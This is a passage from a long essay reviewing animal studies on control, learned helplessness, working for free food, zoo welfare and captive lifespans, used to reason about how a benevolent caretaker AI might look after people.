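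Prolonged shocks excite the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem whose cells release serotonin in many parts of the brain. The serotonin increases fear in some of these places and inhibits escape in others. The signals that excite the nucleus are equally strong whether or not the rat can stop the shocks. But when turning the wheel stops the shocks, a circuit that includes part of the prefrontal cortex detects the connection. The prefrontal cortex then activates inhibitory cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, which reduce the nucleus's activity.

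Researchers tested this by interfering with the prefrontal cortex. When they silenced it during the shocks, rats learned to turn the wheel as quickly as ever, but were later as fearful and as poor at escaping as rats whose wheel did nothing. When they activated it in rats without control, those rats later escaped well. So the protection depended on prefrontal activity, whether or not the rats had control.

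That second result should worry anyone who hopes this research will make a caretaker respect people's choices. A caretaker that valued people's control only for its effects might find it easier to produce those effects directly, with a drug or an electrode. People who think control is worth having for its own sake would see this as a kind of experience machine.

The reversal also changes what the dog experiments imply about being well looked after. Under the original explanation, the dogs were harmed by learning that outcomes didn't depend on their actions, and an animal could learn the same thing from good outcomes it didn't control. Maier and Seligman at first expected "inescapable food" to make animals worse at learning to get food. Under the revised explanation, prolonged bad events cause the harm and control protects against it, so lacking control wouldn't cause this harm in an animal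 that never experiences such events.

A well-treated animal might still be unprepared for later stress. Activating the prefrontal cortex in rats that were receiving no shocks did not protect them later, so protection seems to require both adversity and control over it. Baratta and colleagues remark that a person who experienced only positive events might be unable to develop this protection. Even a very competent caretaker might not prevent bereavement or heartbreak, and people who had never dealt with anything unpleasant could cope badly with them.

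Control also leaves some effects of shock unchanged. After shocks, rats had a weaker preference for sugar water over plain water and ran less on their exercise wheels, whether or not they could stop the shocks. Stress hormones rose equally in both groups. A taste for sugar is a common laboratory measure of an animal's capacity for pleasure, so a hedonist could fairly say that control did not improve the measure that matters most. The clearest benefits of control were in fear, social behaviour and the ability to escape. A week later, rats that had been able to stop the shocks won more contests for a warm place on a cold floor, even against rats that had never been shocked.

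Control did not protect female rats. They learned to turn the wheel as well as males did, but their brains handled the task as a habit, through a circuit that doesn't track whether an action causes its result. When researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex, the females used the same circuit as the males, and control protected them. So an animal can have control and use it competently without benefiting from it. Nobody yet knows whether men and women differ in the same way.

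*Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, a commentary on the reversal, argues that there is still too little evidence to deny that animals learn to be helpless. The review *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* (Tafet and Ortiz Alonso, 2025) links helplessness to a more active dorsal raphe nucleus and less active parts of the prefrontal cortex, and perceived control to the opposite pattern. These patterns fit either view. The experiments that silenced or activated the prefrontal cortex are better evidence for the revised view because they tested the effects of changing brain activity. Both sides agree that control made a difference when the shocks were the same.

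### When the events are pleasant

Because a benevolent caretaker would not give people electric shocks, the more relevant experiments are those that give animals good things and let only some of the animals control the timing.

In an experiment reported in *Science* in 1973, Joffe, Rawson and Mulick reared rats in cages where pressing levers produced food and water and changed the lighting. Yoked rats grew up in identical cages and got the same food, water and light, but their levers did nothing. The researchers then put each rat in an open field, a large bare enclosure that rats find frightening. Frightened rats tend to keep still and defecate. The rats that had grown up with control explored more and defecated less than their yoked partners.

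*Control and Early Socioemotional Development* (Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux, 1986) describes a similar experiment with 20 infant rhesus monkeys, reared in five groups of four. In two groups, the monkeys could operate devices that delivered food, water and treats. Yoked monkeys had devices that didn't work, and got the same things whenever a monkey with a working device earned them. The monkeys with control later showed less fear of a mechanical toy robot and explored more.

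These monkeys had eaten the same treats, so what they received can't explain the difference. The result is also hard to reconcile with the revised theory of helplessness, which holds that control protects an animal only while it is dealing with something bad. Perhaps control over pleasant events works through a different part of the brain. Or perhaps devices that never did anything frustrated the yoked monkeys, and their rearing was less pleasant than it looks.

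The study was small, even more so than the number of monkeys suggests, because infants that grow up together affect one another. Only two groups had control, and one bold monkey could have made its whole group bolder. Monkeys in those groups also got treats when their companions worked the devices, so some could have benefited without earning any treats themselves.

Roma, Champoux and Suomi (2006), in *Environmental Control, Social Context, and Individual Differences in Behavioral and Cortisol Responses*, tested this again in 12 infant monkeys. For 12 weeks, some earned treats by pressing a lever, while yoked monkeys got treats regardless of their own pressing. The monkeys with control pressed more, but the two groups' resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol did not differ. By this measure, getting treats without earning them evidently didn't put the yoked monkeys under constant stress.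 If control over pleasant things helps, the benefit may show mainly when something new or frightening happens, as it did with the robot.

Taking control away from an animal that is used to it may be worse than never giving it any. Maier and Seligman describe an experiment in which Charles Stroebel taught rhesus monkeys to press a lever that cooled their overheated chamber and controlled loud noise, annoying light and mild shocks. He then moved the lever to where the monkeys could see it but not press it. He also stopped the heat, noise and shocks, so they had nothing left to control. At first the monkeys tried frantically to press the lever. Later they became listless and neglected their fur, and some pulled out their hair or spent hours catching insects that weren't there.

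The monkeys couldn't have known that they no longer needed the lever, and they had good reason to fear that the heat would return. A caretaker could explain to people why they no longer needed their old powers. But Stroebel's monkeys are still a warning about a sudden handover, because the people going through it would have spent their lives making their own decisions.

### The dispute over lazy pigeons

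Uncontrollable shocks seemed to teach animals that effort was pointless. If free food did the same, comfort alone might make them helpless. A 1972 study by Engberg, Hansen, Welker and Thomas seemed to show this effect in pigeons. The researchers trained one group to press a treadle for food, gave a second group food regardless of what they did, and gave a third only enough to learn where food appeared. They then lit up a small disc, or key, from time to time and followed it with food whether or not the pigeon pecked it. Pigeons normally start pecking the key. The treadle group started soonest and the free-food group started last, and the researchers called the free-food group's slowness "learned laziness".

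Gamzu, Williams and Schwartz (1973) disputed this interpretation in *Pitfalls Of Organismic Concepts*. According to Maier and Seligman, one of their objections was that pigeons peck a lighted key largely because they associate it with food, much as a dog salivates at a bell. The food comes whether or not the pigeon pecks, so pecking gains it nothing. They also argued that both groups of trained birds had learned habits that competed with pecking. The working birds pressed the treadle, and the free-food birds stood by the food hopper. Engberg and colleagues removed the treadle before the test but had to leave the hopper, so only the free-food birds' habit could still interfere with pecking.

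Schwartz, Reisberg and Vollmeck (1974), in *Effects Of Treadle Training On Autoshaped Keypecking*, repeated the comparison and found that earlier training made very little difference to how pigeons learned to peck. Once they had learned, the free-food birds pecked less than untrained birds, but so did the birds that had worked for food if their treadle was still in the cage, as one would expect if an old habit was interfering. When the researchers arranged for a peck to cancel the food, the birds that had worked for food pecked much more than the others, so what had been taken for industriousness lost them food.

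Welker, one of the original researchers, answered the critics with a better test. He taught some pigeons to peck a key for food, gave others free food, and then let all of them earn food by pressing a treadle while the key was still there. The free-food birds were again slower to learn, and the gap widened when each meal took three presses. The birds had to do useful work in this test, and those trained to peck could still be distracted by the key. But the result doesn't show that the free-food birds had become generally passive, since they may have waited where food had always come. Caplan (1974), in *Determinants of "Pre-Moral" Development in Pigeons*, trained pigeons to peck a key before helping themselves to food. Earlier free food hardly affected how they learned this, but it made them less likely to keep doing it.

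So free rewards can slow some later learning, though the size of the effect depends heavily on the test. None of these pigeons behaved like the dogs that sat through shocks they could have escaped. A pigeon that waits by a reliable hopper is acting sensibly on its experience, and it will be in trouble only if the hopper stops. We are assuming that the caretaker AI's supply never stops. Maier and Seligman themselves warned in 1976 that many experiments on unearned rewards had other possible explanations. The evidence since then gives no good reason to think unearned comfort alone makes an animal helpless.

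### Care that answers and care that anticipates

Yoked animals with pleasant lives also differ from humans under an AI caretaker in ways that have little to do with control. A rat with a working lever presses it when hungry, so its yoked partner gets food when the first rat is hungry. Only the rat with the lever knows when food is coming. Some of the extra fear in yoked animals may come from this bad timing and uncertainty. A superintelligent caretaker could time each meal perfectly and announce it in advance.

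But a caretaker that watches for signs of hunger and responds to them gives the animal control, by Maier and Seligman's definition, because what the animal does changes what it gets. The baby in Hinton's comparison has this kind of control when it cries and its mother feeds it. The yoked experiments therefore count only against care that ignores what the animal does. This could include care that predicts needs so well that it meets them all before the animal acts.

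An AI that wanted only the widow's welfare would have some reason to wait for her to ask, or to leave her things to do for herself, because this might make her less fearful and more willing to explore or better able to cope with trouble. It could do this in a care home as easily as in her own house. The rats and monkeys seem to have benefited from controlling food, water, light and treats, but the researchers still decided where they lived.

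## Do animals prefer to work for what they could have free?

The yoked experiments gave some animals control over their food and denied it to others, so no animal could choose between the two arrangements. In a simpler experiment, each animal can either press a lever for food or eat identical food from a nearby dish. If it wants only to eat, it should ignore the lever, but many animals press it anyway. Psychologists call this behavior contrafreeloading.

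If animals prefer to earn their food, a caretaker AI that handed people everything might take away something they would have chosen. But an animal that does some work for its food doesn't necessarily prefer to work.

### From Jensen's rats to pet cats

The psychologist Glen Jensen described the behaviour in 1963. He trained some 200 rats to press a bar for food, then gave each rat one session with both the bar and a dish of free food. Rats with more training earned more of their food by pressing the bar. But Taylor (1972) pointed out in *A limitation of the contrafreeloading phenomenon* that only rats that had already pressed the bar more than 640 times earned over half their food this way.

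Taylor trained 25 rats until each had earned 1,000 pellets by pressing a bar, then let them choose between the bar and a dish of free food for 20 minutes a day over 15 days. They slightly preferred the dish on the first day, and the preference grew over time. Only 3 of the 25 preferred the bar. In a second experiment, with thirsty rats and water, none preferred to work, and by the end they were taking about 95 per cent of their water free. Jensen tested his rats on a single day, so he may have measured a habit that would have faded with more testing.

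Other researchers have since seen contrafreeloading in many species, including mink, goats, giraffes, crows and chimpanzees, according to *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage in Healthy and Feather Damaging Grey Parrots*. Most of these animals were willing to do some work for food, but far fewer studies have shown that a species prefers working for food. In *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference to contrafreeload*, Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere (2024) tabulated earlier research and found no study that had assessed preference in goats, cattle, pigeons or chimpanzees. For rats, their table lists five studies that found a preference and two that did not, but it omits Taylor's. *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task* says that no one had reported the behaviour in animals living in the wild.

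Pet cats are the main exception. Delgado, Han and Bain (2021), in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food over food that requires effort*, tested 17 at home. In each of ten half-hour trials, a cat could eat from an open tray or use a paw to scoop food from a puzzle that held the same amount. No cat ate more from the puzzle than from the tray. Delgado and colleagues classed eight cats as freeloaders, five as weak contrafreeloaders and four as willing contrafreeloaders. The four willing cats ate most of the food in front of them, so they may have turned to the puzzle only because the tray was running out.

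One possible reason is that cats hunt by sitting and waiting, while most of the species tested search for their food. But cats will leave a meal to hunt, so a plastic puzzle may be the wrong kind of work for them.

Dogs were a little keener to work for their food. Rothkoff and colleagues gave 38 pet dogs a tray of food and a snuffle mat, a piece of matting with food hidden among strips of fabric. Over about ten meals each, the dogs went to the mat first 26 per cent of the time on average. Thirty did so at least once, but only one did it often enough to count as preferring the mat. Yet every dog left the tray at some point to search the mat while there was still food on the tray. Counting only first choices misses this switching, which seems to show that the dogs wanted both.

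### What makes animals work more or less

Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus (1997) reviewed this research in *Free food or earned food?* and concluded that animals of many species prefer to work for food unless they are quite hungry. This effect of hunger may explain why most of Taylor's rats, which had gone 23 hours without food, pressed the bar more as each session went on and they filled up, and why the fatter dogs in Rothkoff's study went to the mat first more often.

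Animals also work less as the work gets harder, but moderate effort doesn't deter them, even when the free food is more plentiful. Anselme (2018) describes gerbils that preferred to dig for 200 sunflower seeds in a bowl of sand even though another bowl held 1,000 seeds and no sand.

Practice increases contrafreeloading, as in Jensen's rats, and so does a dull upbringing. Coburn and Tarte (1976), in *The effect of rearing environments on the contrafreeloading phenomenon in rats*, reared eight rats in bare or enriched surroundings for 39 days after weaning. The rats then lived for about four weeks in chambers with both free food and a lever that delivered food. The rats from bare surroundings soon learned to press the lever and continued to prefer it to the free food, while those from enriched surroundings did not. The sample was very small, but the result suggests that some contrafreeloading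 is a response to boredom.

The effect of uncertainty is less clear. Inglis and colleagues thought animals work for food to keep track of a source that is currently second best, because it may unexpectedly become the best. If so, one might expect animals to work more when food sources are less predictable, but Forkman found that gerbils worked less when the quality of each source varied a lot between sessions. He suggested that information about such changeable sources would soon be useless. But he could also have explained the opposite result, by saying that gerbils in stable surroundings had nothing left to learn, so his finding gives the theory little support.

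### Why they do it

The information theory makes the clearer prediction that animals should stop working for food once they can learn the same thing by looking. Bean, Mason and Bateson (1999), in *Contrafreeloading in starlings*, tested this with eight birds. Each had an open dish of turkey crumbs and a second dish with 50 grams of crumbs mixed into 400 grams of sand, under a plastic membrane that the bird had to pierce with its beak. The starlings ate more from the open dish when the membrane was transparent, but more from the sand when it was opaque. The work was the same in both cases, and an earlier test had found no sign that the birds could smell the food.

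Bean and colleagues then checked whether the work taught the birds anything. Twelve other starlings spent three days with four dishes: one full of crumbs, two with different amounts of crumbs hidden in sand, and one with only sand. On the fourth day the researchers took away the full dish and put only sand in the other three. Nine of the twelve birds went first to the dish that had held more of the hidden crumbs.

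So the starlings had learned something useful. Eight hours without food made them work less for it, but they did not do detectably worse in the test, choosing the right dish about as often. If the purpose of the work is to gather information, the birds should have learned less when they worked less. The experiment may have been too small to show a difference, or the birds may have learned enough from a few pecks.

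Another theory is that animals enjoy the activity itself. Neuringer (1969), in *Animals respond for food in the presence of free food*, found that pigeons pecked a disk for grain and rats pressed a lever for pellets even when the same food was free, and concluded that producing food can be its own reward. But starlings that simply liked probing sand should have probed as much under either membrane, and they probed much less when they could see the food. Bean and colleagues rejected the theory for this reason. That goes a little too far, since the birds may have enjoyed probing and also had another reason to do it.

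A related idea, which the goat study attributes to the psychologist Robert White, is that animals need to control and change their surroundings and find it rewarding when they succeed. This idea is the closest to what the yoked experiments tested. Rothkoff and colleagues cite evidence that rats would rather press a lever for food than have it arrive at the same rate whatever they do. But the starlings had equal control over the sand they could see into and the sand they couldn't, so a need for control doesn't explain their choice either.

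Earned food also tends to come with sights and sounds, such as a feeder clicking and a pellet dropping, and an animal in a bare cage may be working partly for these. In one study that Rothkoff and colleagues list, Siamese fighting fish learned to work for a look in a mirror when another mirror was free. But these sights and sounds don't seem to be the whole explanation. If they were, animals would lose interest in working once the free food came with the same clicks, or once the work produced none. Starlings and gerbils still dig for food in sand, even though digging sets off no feeder.

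Habit would explain why Jensen's best-trained rats pressed most and why Taylor's gradually gave up, but not why an untrained animal starts working when there is free food beside it. Welker and Weidenman (1978), in *Do rats and pigeons readily acquire instrumental responses for food in the presence of free food?*, complained that an earlier review had blurred this distinction between learning to work and continuing to work. Coburn and Tarte's rats are evidence against habit because they had never seen a lever before, yet those from bare surroundings learned to use it.

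Animals may instead choose to work for food because they are wary of an unfamiliar dish, which psychologists call neophobia. The starlings had practised on both kinds of covered dish before the experiment, so wariness of the open dish should have made them choose the sand every time. But they preferred the open dish whenever the membrane was transparent.

None of these theories explains all the results. Information gathering has the best support in starlings and gerbils, at least when the food is hidden. Habit and boredom may explain most lever pressing by rats.

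### Junglefowl and laying hens

Comparing chickens with their living wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, can show how this motive changes over many generations of human care. In 2002 Lindqvist, Schütz and Jensen (a different Jensen) compared junglefowl with White Leghorns, an egg-laying breed. The junglefowl worked for food more than the Leghorns did. *Domestication effects on foraging behaviour*, Lindqvist's doctoral thesis, reports that going without food did not change the gap between them. This suggests that the difference is at least partly genetic and not just a result of the Leghorns being hungrier.

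The laying hens also learned less than the junglefowl about other food sources while foraging, and were worse at learning where food was. When conditions changed, the junglefowl used what they had learned. After chronic stress, junglefowl began eating sooner in a test of this kind, while laying hens took longer.

Breeders didn't set out to make hens less interested in foraging. The thesis suggests that selecting birds for high egg production leaves them with fewer resources for other things, such as exploring. A caretaker could in principle unintentionally weaken a motive in the same way if it favoured some other trait for long enough. But a caretaker AI need not control who has children the way farmers control which hens breed. The layers' ancestors also had easy access to food while being intensely selected for egg production, so the comparison can't show that an easy life alone would have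 had this effect.

The hens still help test what counts as a loss. If they no longer want to search for food, a desire theory of welfare gives little reason to pity them for not searching. They have clearly lost some ability to cope when the food moves, but like the pigeons that waited by the hopper, they are worse off only if the supply fails.

### What a caretaker could offer

Animals in these experiments usually ate both the free food and the food they had to work for. Zoo animals do the same when keepers hide part of their meals. *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* describes captive maned wolves that got half their diet by searching for food scattered in the vegetation, although they could stop at any time and eat free food from a tray.

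A caretaker that copied these conditions would bring the widow her dinner every evening and also keep her kitchen stocked, so that she could cook when she felt like it. Contrafreeloading doesn't support withholding her dinner until she cooks, because an animal's work is a choice only when it can eat without working. Hunger doesn't make animals more inclined to work either, since hungry animals go straight for the easy food.

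An animal's choice is also only indirect evidence about its welfare. Delgado and colleagues mention case studies in which cats lost weight and behaved better after their owners introduced food puzzles. So a cat that prefers the tray might still be healthier with the puzzle, and an owner who took the tray away for that reason would be mildly paternalistic. We can't determine from contrafreeloading studies whether the owner would be right, because they only measure what animals choose, which for most cats is the tray.

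If animals work mainly because the free supply might fail, a perfectly reliable caretaker would remove that reason to work. Unlike starlings, people could be told that the supply was reliable. But if they couldn't check the AI's promises, they might sensibly want to keep growing some food and practising medicine, even if the AI did both better. An AI that understood this would not treat their efforts as a waste of time.

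The kind of work the AI gave people would also matter. Coburn and Tarte's rats used the lever if they had grown up with almost nothing else, but those with a richer upbringing mostly left it alone. People with full lives might have as little interest in chores that a caretaker invented to keep them busy.

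## How do animals fare under human care?

Most experiments on control and free food last minutes or weeks. Zoos, farms and stables keep animals for their whole lives, so they provide better evidence of how a caretaker's good intentions affect animals in the long run. Many keepers try to give their animals a good life, and over the past 60 years they have changed their minds several times about what that means.

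### What keepers aim for

Farmers and vets used to judge animals mainly by their health and output, so a hen that laid plenty of eggs was presumably doing well. In 1965 a British government committee on intensive farming, chaired by the zoologist F. W. R. Brambell, concluded that health and output weren't enough to judge by. It said animals should at least have room to turn round, lie down, groom themselves and stretch their limbs.

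The UK's Farm Animal Welfare Council later developed this idea into the Five Freedoms. Animals should be free from hunger and thirst, from discomfort, from pain, injury and disease, and from fear and distress, and they should be free to behave in ways normal for their species. A keeper can supply food, shelter, medicine and safety without the animal doing anything, but has to leave the animal room to carry out its normal behavior itself.

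*The 2020 Five Domains Model* (Mellor, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2020) sets out a more detailed scheme that many assessors now use. The original version, from 1994, was designed to grade the harm that experiments did to animals. It listed only thirst, hunger, anxiety, fear, pain and a catch-all "distress", partly because many scientists at the time were reluctant to discuss animals' feelings. From the early 2000s, researchers paid more attention to pleasure, because an animal with no problems could still have little to enjoy.

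In the 2020 version, an assessor looks at an animal's nutrition, physical environment, health and behavioural interactions, and uses these to infer the fifth domain, its mental state. The section on behaviour is mostly about agency, which Mellor and colleagues describe as an animal's tendency to engage with its surroundings more than its immediate needs require, and so gain knowledge and skills it may need later.

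One of their examples is a stabled horse. Its concentrated feed meets all its nutritional needs, but it can't spend much of the day grazing, which horses are strongly motivated to do. Assessors grade harms from A (none) to E (very severe) and benefits from 0 to +++. The grades below are invented for two imaginary horses, one living alone in a good stable and the other living with companions in a field.

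| Domain | Horse in the stable | Horse in the field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nutrition | A, + | B, + |
| Physical environment | A, ++ | B, ++ |
| Health | A, ++ | B, ++ |
| Behavioural interactions | D, 0 | A, +++ |

The stable is slightly better on food, surroundings and health, because the horse in the field sometimes gets cold or kicked. The stable does badly only on behaviour, since its horse can't graze, roam or choose its company. Mellor and colleagues don't combine such grades into an overall score for quality of life, because nobody knows how to weigh a month of boredom against a sore leg. The owner has to judge whether the stable's advantages make up for the boredom. An opportunity counts towards a good grade only if the animal uses it.

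*Rethinking the utility of the Five Domains model* classes the model as hedonist, meaning that it judges welfare by how animals feel. So people who wanted animals to feel better ended up grading how much the animals could do for themselves. This took them decades, and the animals couldn't explain what was wrong.

### Do animals live longer in zoos?

Lifespan is easier to measure than feelings. *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits* (Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues, 2016) compared wild and zoo populations of more than 50 mammal species. In 84 per cent of the species, including all the carnivores, the zoo animals lived longer. Fast-breeding, short-lived species gained the most, because predators, disease and competition kill so many of them in the wild. Slow-breeding, long-lived species gained less, and some died slightly earlier in zoos.

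These figures leave out deaths in infancy. Tidière and colleagues defined longevity as the age by which 90 per cent of the animals that survived their first year had died. They also had to use generations that had already died out, so for long-lived species the results mostly reflect how zoos used to be run.

Elephants were the best-known exception. *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2008) compared females in European zoos with elephants in Kenya's Amboseli National Park and in Burma's timber industry. Zoo-born African elephants lived for a median of 16.9 years. In Amboseli the median was 56 years excluding elephants killed by people, and 35.9 years including them. Among Asian elephants born in captivity, the medians were 18.9 years in zoos and 41.7 years in the timber industry.

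Lack of freedom can't fully explain this gap, because the timber elephants were not free either. They hauled logs for people, though they usually foraged in the forest at night. Among Asian elephants in zoos, those born there died earlier as adults than those taken from the wild, which had typically arrived at zoos at about the age of three. Clubb and colleagues concluded that something before birth or in early infancy had harmed the zoo-born animals, and they suspected stress, obesity or both.

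Zoos have since improved. A study of more than 3,000 zoo elephants, led by the Zoological Society of London (ZSL, 2026), found that life expectancy rose by up to 21 per cent for females and 44 per cent for males between the years before and after 1992. Zoo elephants now survive about as well as the Amboseli and timber elephants, or better. Species360's *ZIMS in Research* links the improvement to softer floors, larger and more varied enclosures, better veterinary care and more natural herds. Species360 was a partner in the study and runs the database of zoo records it used.

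Chris Lewis works for Born Free, a charity that wants to phase out elephants in British zoos. In *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?*, he replied that average life expectancy in zoos was still only 30 to 40 years, and that the figures for wild African elephants included those killed by people. Asian infants of both sexes and female African infants were also still less likely to reach their first birthday in zoos than in the comparison populations. His main objection, however, was that even adequate care "is not the same as freedom", which no improvement in survival could change.

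The rapid improvement suggests that zoo elephants used to die young largely because their keepers didn't know how to look after them. We are assuming that a caretaker AI would know how to look after humans, so the old figures are only weak evidence that it would do so badly. But they do show that carers can look after an animal badly for decades even when they want to keep it alive.

A long life can also hide poor physical condition. According to *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins*, king penguins in zoos live a median of nearly 21 years, compared with 13.5 in the wild. Yet chemical marks on their DNA suggest that the zoo penguins' bodies age faster. Zoos seem to lengthen their lives by protecting them from starvation and predators, though the easier life may be less healthy in other ways.

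### Why some carnivores pace

Carnivores generally live longer in zoos, but many spend hours a day walking the same short route. Researchers call this pacing stereotypic behaviour and usually take it as a sign of poor welfare. Polar bears have consistently survived better in zoos than in the wild, according to *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances*. But Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues (2023) collected studies of captive carnivores for *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles* and found that polar bears that paced typically did so for about half the time they were observed.

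In 2003 Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason found that carnivores with large home ranges in the wild paced more in captivity. Scientific American reported at the time that a typical polar bear enclosure is a millionth the size of the animal's smallest range in the wild. Lack of space may have caused the pacing, but species with large ranges also differ in other ways, such as being bigger and travelling further each day, and any of these differences could have been the cause.

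Bandeli and colleagues tested several of them. The best predictor was how much a species moves around within its range over the year. They treated each range as a circle and calculated:

Ratio = distance travelled in a day ÷ distance around the edge of the range

In a day, a red fox walks 1.17 times the distance around its whole range. For a wolf, the ratio is only 0.08. It uses a small part of its range for a while and then moves elsewhere. Species with low ratios paced more in captivity and lost more of their young. Even without the polar bear, an extreme case, the ratio accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in pacing between species and 16 per cent of the variation in deaths among the young. Range size made no clear difference of its own in an analysis that controlled for the ratio and left out the polar bear.

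An animal that lives like a wolf regularly has to decide whether to stay or leave, and where to go next. Bandeli and colleagues suggest that such animals may pace because they are trying to relocate and can't. If so, a bigger enclosure wouldn't be enough. The animals might need more control over where they live, more novelty, or more problems to solve. A wandering life provides all three, so the comparison can't show which matters most.

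Whether a bear needs novelty or control would make a big difference to a caretaker. A keeper can provide novelty by moving the bear to a new enclosure every month without giving it a choice. If the bear needs control, it has to be able to decide when to move.

Some animals may pace because they are waiting for their keepers rather than trying to travel. *Is stereotypic behaviour in polar bears heterogenous in nature?* describes two bears at Brookfield Zoo in Chicago that usually paced where they could best see approaching keepers, who controlled the interesting parts of the bears' day.

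Other carnivores adapt to captivity much more easily. Red foxes and American mink, which both have fairly high ratios, breed even on fur farms. This suggests that how much an animal loses by staying in one place depends on how its species lives, though it doesn't show that foxes and mink enjoy living on fur farms.

### Doors and switches

Zoos can give animals more control simply by leaving a door open. Owen, Swaisgood and colleagues (2005), in *Enclosure choice and well‐being in giant pandas*, studied four pandas that sometimes had to stay in their exhibit and sometimes could also enter their bedrooms. When they had the choice, the pandas seemed less agitated and had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their urine, though they were no more active. *Issues of choice and control* (2006) similarly reports that two sibling polar bears paced less and played together more when they could enter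 their indoor dens.

Six animals is a tiny sample. Besides a choice, an open door gives the animals extra space, a change of scene and somewhere to get away from visitors. The pandas might have been just as calm if a keeper had moved them back and forth at the right times.

A yoked design can separate the effect of control from these other benefits. *The psychology of control* (Buchanan-Smith and Badihi, 2012) used one with marmosets, which are small South American monkeys. Twelve pairs could switch on an extra cage light that also gave off heat. Another twelve got the light whenever the first group switched it on. Judging by the monkeys' activity and scent marking, the extra light was good for them in general, but control over it had a larger effect. Twenty-four pairs is a respectable number for this kind of research. As in the other yoked experiments, though, some of the benefit of control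 may have come from better timing.

In the 1960s, the biologist Lee Kavanau let white-footed mice change their lighting and start or stop a motorised running wheel. When he changed the light level, they tended to change it back. When he started the wheel, they stopped it, although they often started it themselves. Browning and Veit (2021), in *Freedom and Animal Welfare*, describe monkeys that used a switch to brighten a dim enclosure and darken a bright one, and take such results as a sign that animals value control itself.

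The monkeys may have liked medium light, or a change. Such preferences are a harder explanation for the wheel, because the mice rejected something they would have chosen for themselves. But a wheel that starts without warning is more alarming than one a mouse has just switched on, so the mice may have objected to the surprise and not to Kavanau's control. Similarly, people who find their kitchen rearranged often put everything back, even if the new arrangement is sensible, and they could be objecting to the surprise or to someone else's making the decision.

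Researchers have also tried giving farm animals more to do. Birger Puppe and colleagues taught each pig to go to a feeding station when it heard its own sound signal and press a button for food. These pigs spent less time rubbing their snouts on other pigs' bellies, a common problem in bare pens, and seemed less fearful in unfamiliar surroundings than pigs fed in the ordinary way. But they had new sounds, puzzles and exercise as well as more influence over their meals, and any of these could have helped them. Jan Langbein and colleagues let dwarf goats earn water by picking the right shape on a screen, and the goats kept using the screen even when they could get water from an ordinary drinker. This is another case of contrafreeloading, which is only indirect evidence about welfare.

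In each of these experiments, animals controlled one or two things while people controlled everything else. The results suggest that a caretaker could improve a captive's life with something as simple as a door or a switch, but they don't show that the captive would be better off without a caretaker.

### Is freedom good for an animal in itself?

The ethologist Marek Špinka, whose work Mellor and colleagues cite, treats agency as a central part of an animal's welfare, not just a way to get food or safety. On this account, an animal with no chance to explore or practise new skills lacks part of a good life, even if its keeper meets all its other needs.

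Browning and Veit think freedom matters to an animal's welfare only if it affects how the animal feels. It could do so directly, if animals enjoy making choices. Browning and Veit think this is quite likely, because animals that take the initiative tend to survive and breed better, so evolution may well have made initiative enjoyable. Freedom could also help indirectly, by letting an animal find the shade, food or company it prefers. In either case, a good enough zoo could provide much of what matters.

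Browning and Veit discuss a thought experiment by the philosopher Dale Jamieson, in which an animal would have exactly the same quality of life in a zoo as in the wild, and keeping it in the zoo would bring no other benefit to anyone. Jamieson thinks most people would say it is better for the animal to be free. Browning and Veit reply that people may prefer this for reasons that don't show the animal itself is better off. They might think it wrong to interfere with animals, or find wild animals more beautiful.

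Browning and Veit also think people exaggerate how free wild animals are. They quote Heini Hediger, a founder of zoo biology, who argued that "the free animal does not live in freedom". A wild animal usually stays in a small area, follows the same paths and avoids its neighbours' territory. It eats what is in season and hides when predators are about, and many males never get to mate. A zoo takes away some of an animal's choices, but it also removes the hunger and danger that limit its choices in the wild.

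This comparison is fair but incomplete, because it treats a neighbour's territory and a locked gate as the same kind of limit. Republican philosophers like Pettit would say that a keeper is an animal's master, while a drought only restricts it. Browning and Veit would probably answer that an elephant can't tell the difference. They doubt that most animals can think of themselves as free or captive, and they follow the philosopher Alasdair Cochrane in arguing that most animals can't form and revise plans for their lives. Such an animal could enjoy making choices without caring who had the final say.

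Browning and Veit want researchers to settle the matter by comparing the welfare of wild and captive animals with similar resources, and by following captive animals after their release. If the free animals did better despite having the same food, space and company, freedom itself would seem to improve their welfare. Such studies would be very hard, because release changes nearly everything about an animal's life. They also wouldn't settle the whole dispute, because measuring an animal's contentment can't show whether agency is part of a good life.

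In practice, both sides can agree that a keeper has reason to give animals choices, since animals often seem to do better with more to decide. The disagreement matters most for an animal that seems perfectly content without any choices. Browning and Veit would have a welfare reason to offer it some only if it would enjoy them, while anyone who valued agency for its own sake would have one even if it wouldn't.

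### Comfort and dependence

A kind caretaker might also do harm slowly, by making those in its care unable to cope without it. People sometimes cite a colony of mice that John Calhoun set up in 1968 at the US National Institute of Mental Health. He put eight mice in a large pen with plentiful food, water and nesting material, and no predators. Their numbers rose to about 2,200. By then many females had stopped caring for their young, and some males avoided the other mice and did little except eat, sleep and groom. Breeding stopped, and the colony eventually died out.

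Calhoun's mice were extremely crowded and could not leave, although their story is popular as a warning about comfort. Calhoun blamed the crowding, which forced the mice into constant contact and left young ones with no place in the group. To test the effect of comfort alone, he would have needed a similar colony with the same supplies and far fewer mice. Many laboratory mice have free food and no predators, and they keep breeding. A caretaker AI could keep people comfortable without crowding them.

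Dogs are a better test, because they have lived with people for thousands of years and their wild relatives are still around for comparison. In 2015 the animal behaviour researcher Monique Udell gave wolves, pet dogs and shelter dogs a box of food that they could open with some effort. On average, 80 per cent of the wolves succeeded, compared with 5 per cent of the dogs. The dogs did no better alone than with a familiar person standing quietly nearby, so they weren't failing just because they expected the person to step in. When the person encouraged them, they spent more time on the box, but only a few more opened it.

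Being looked after may not be the main reason the dogs gave up. Marshall-Pescini, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *The role of domestication and experience in ‘looking back’ towards humans*, tested a wider range of animals on a puzzle that had become impossible to solve: wolves and dogs with similar upbringings, pet dogs, and free-ranging dogs, which mostly have to find their own food. The wolves kept trying for longer than any group of dogs. If being looked after were the main cause, the free-ranging dogs should have been more like the wolves.

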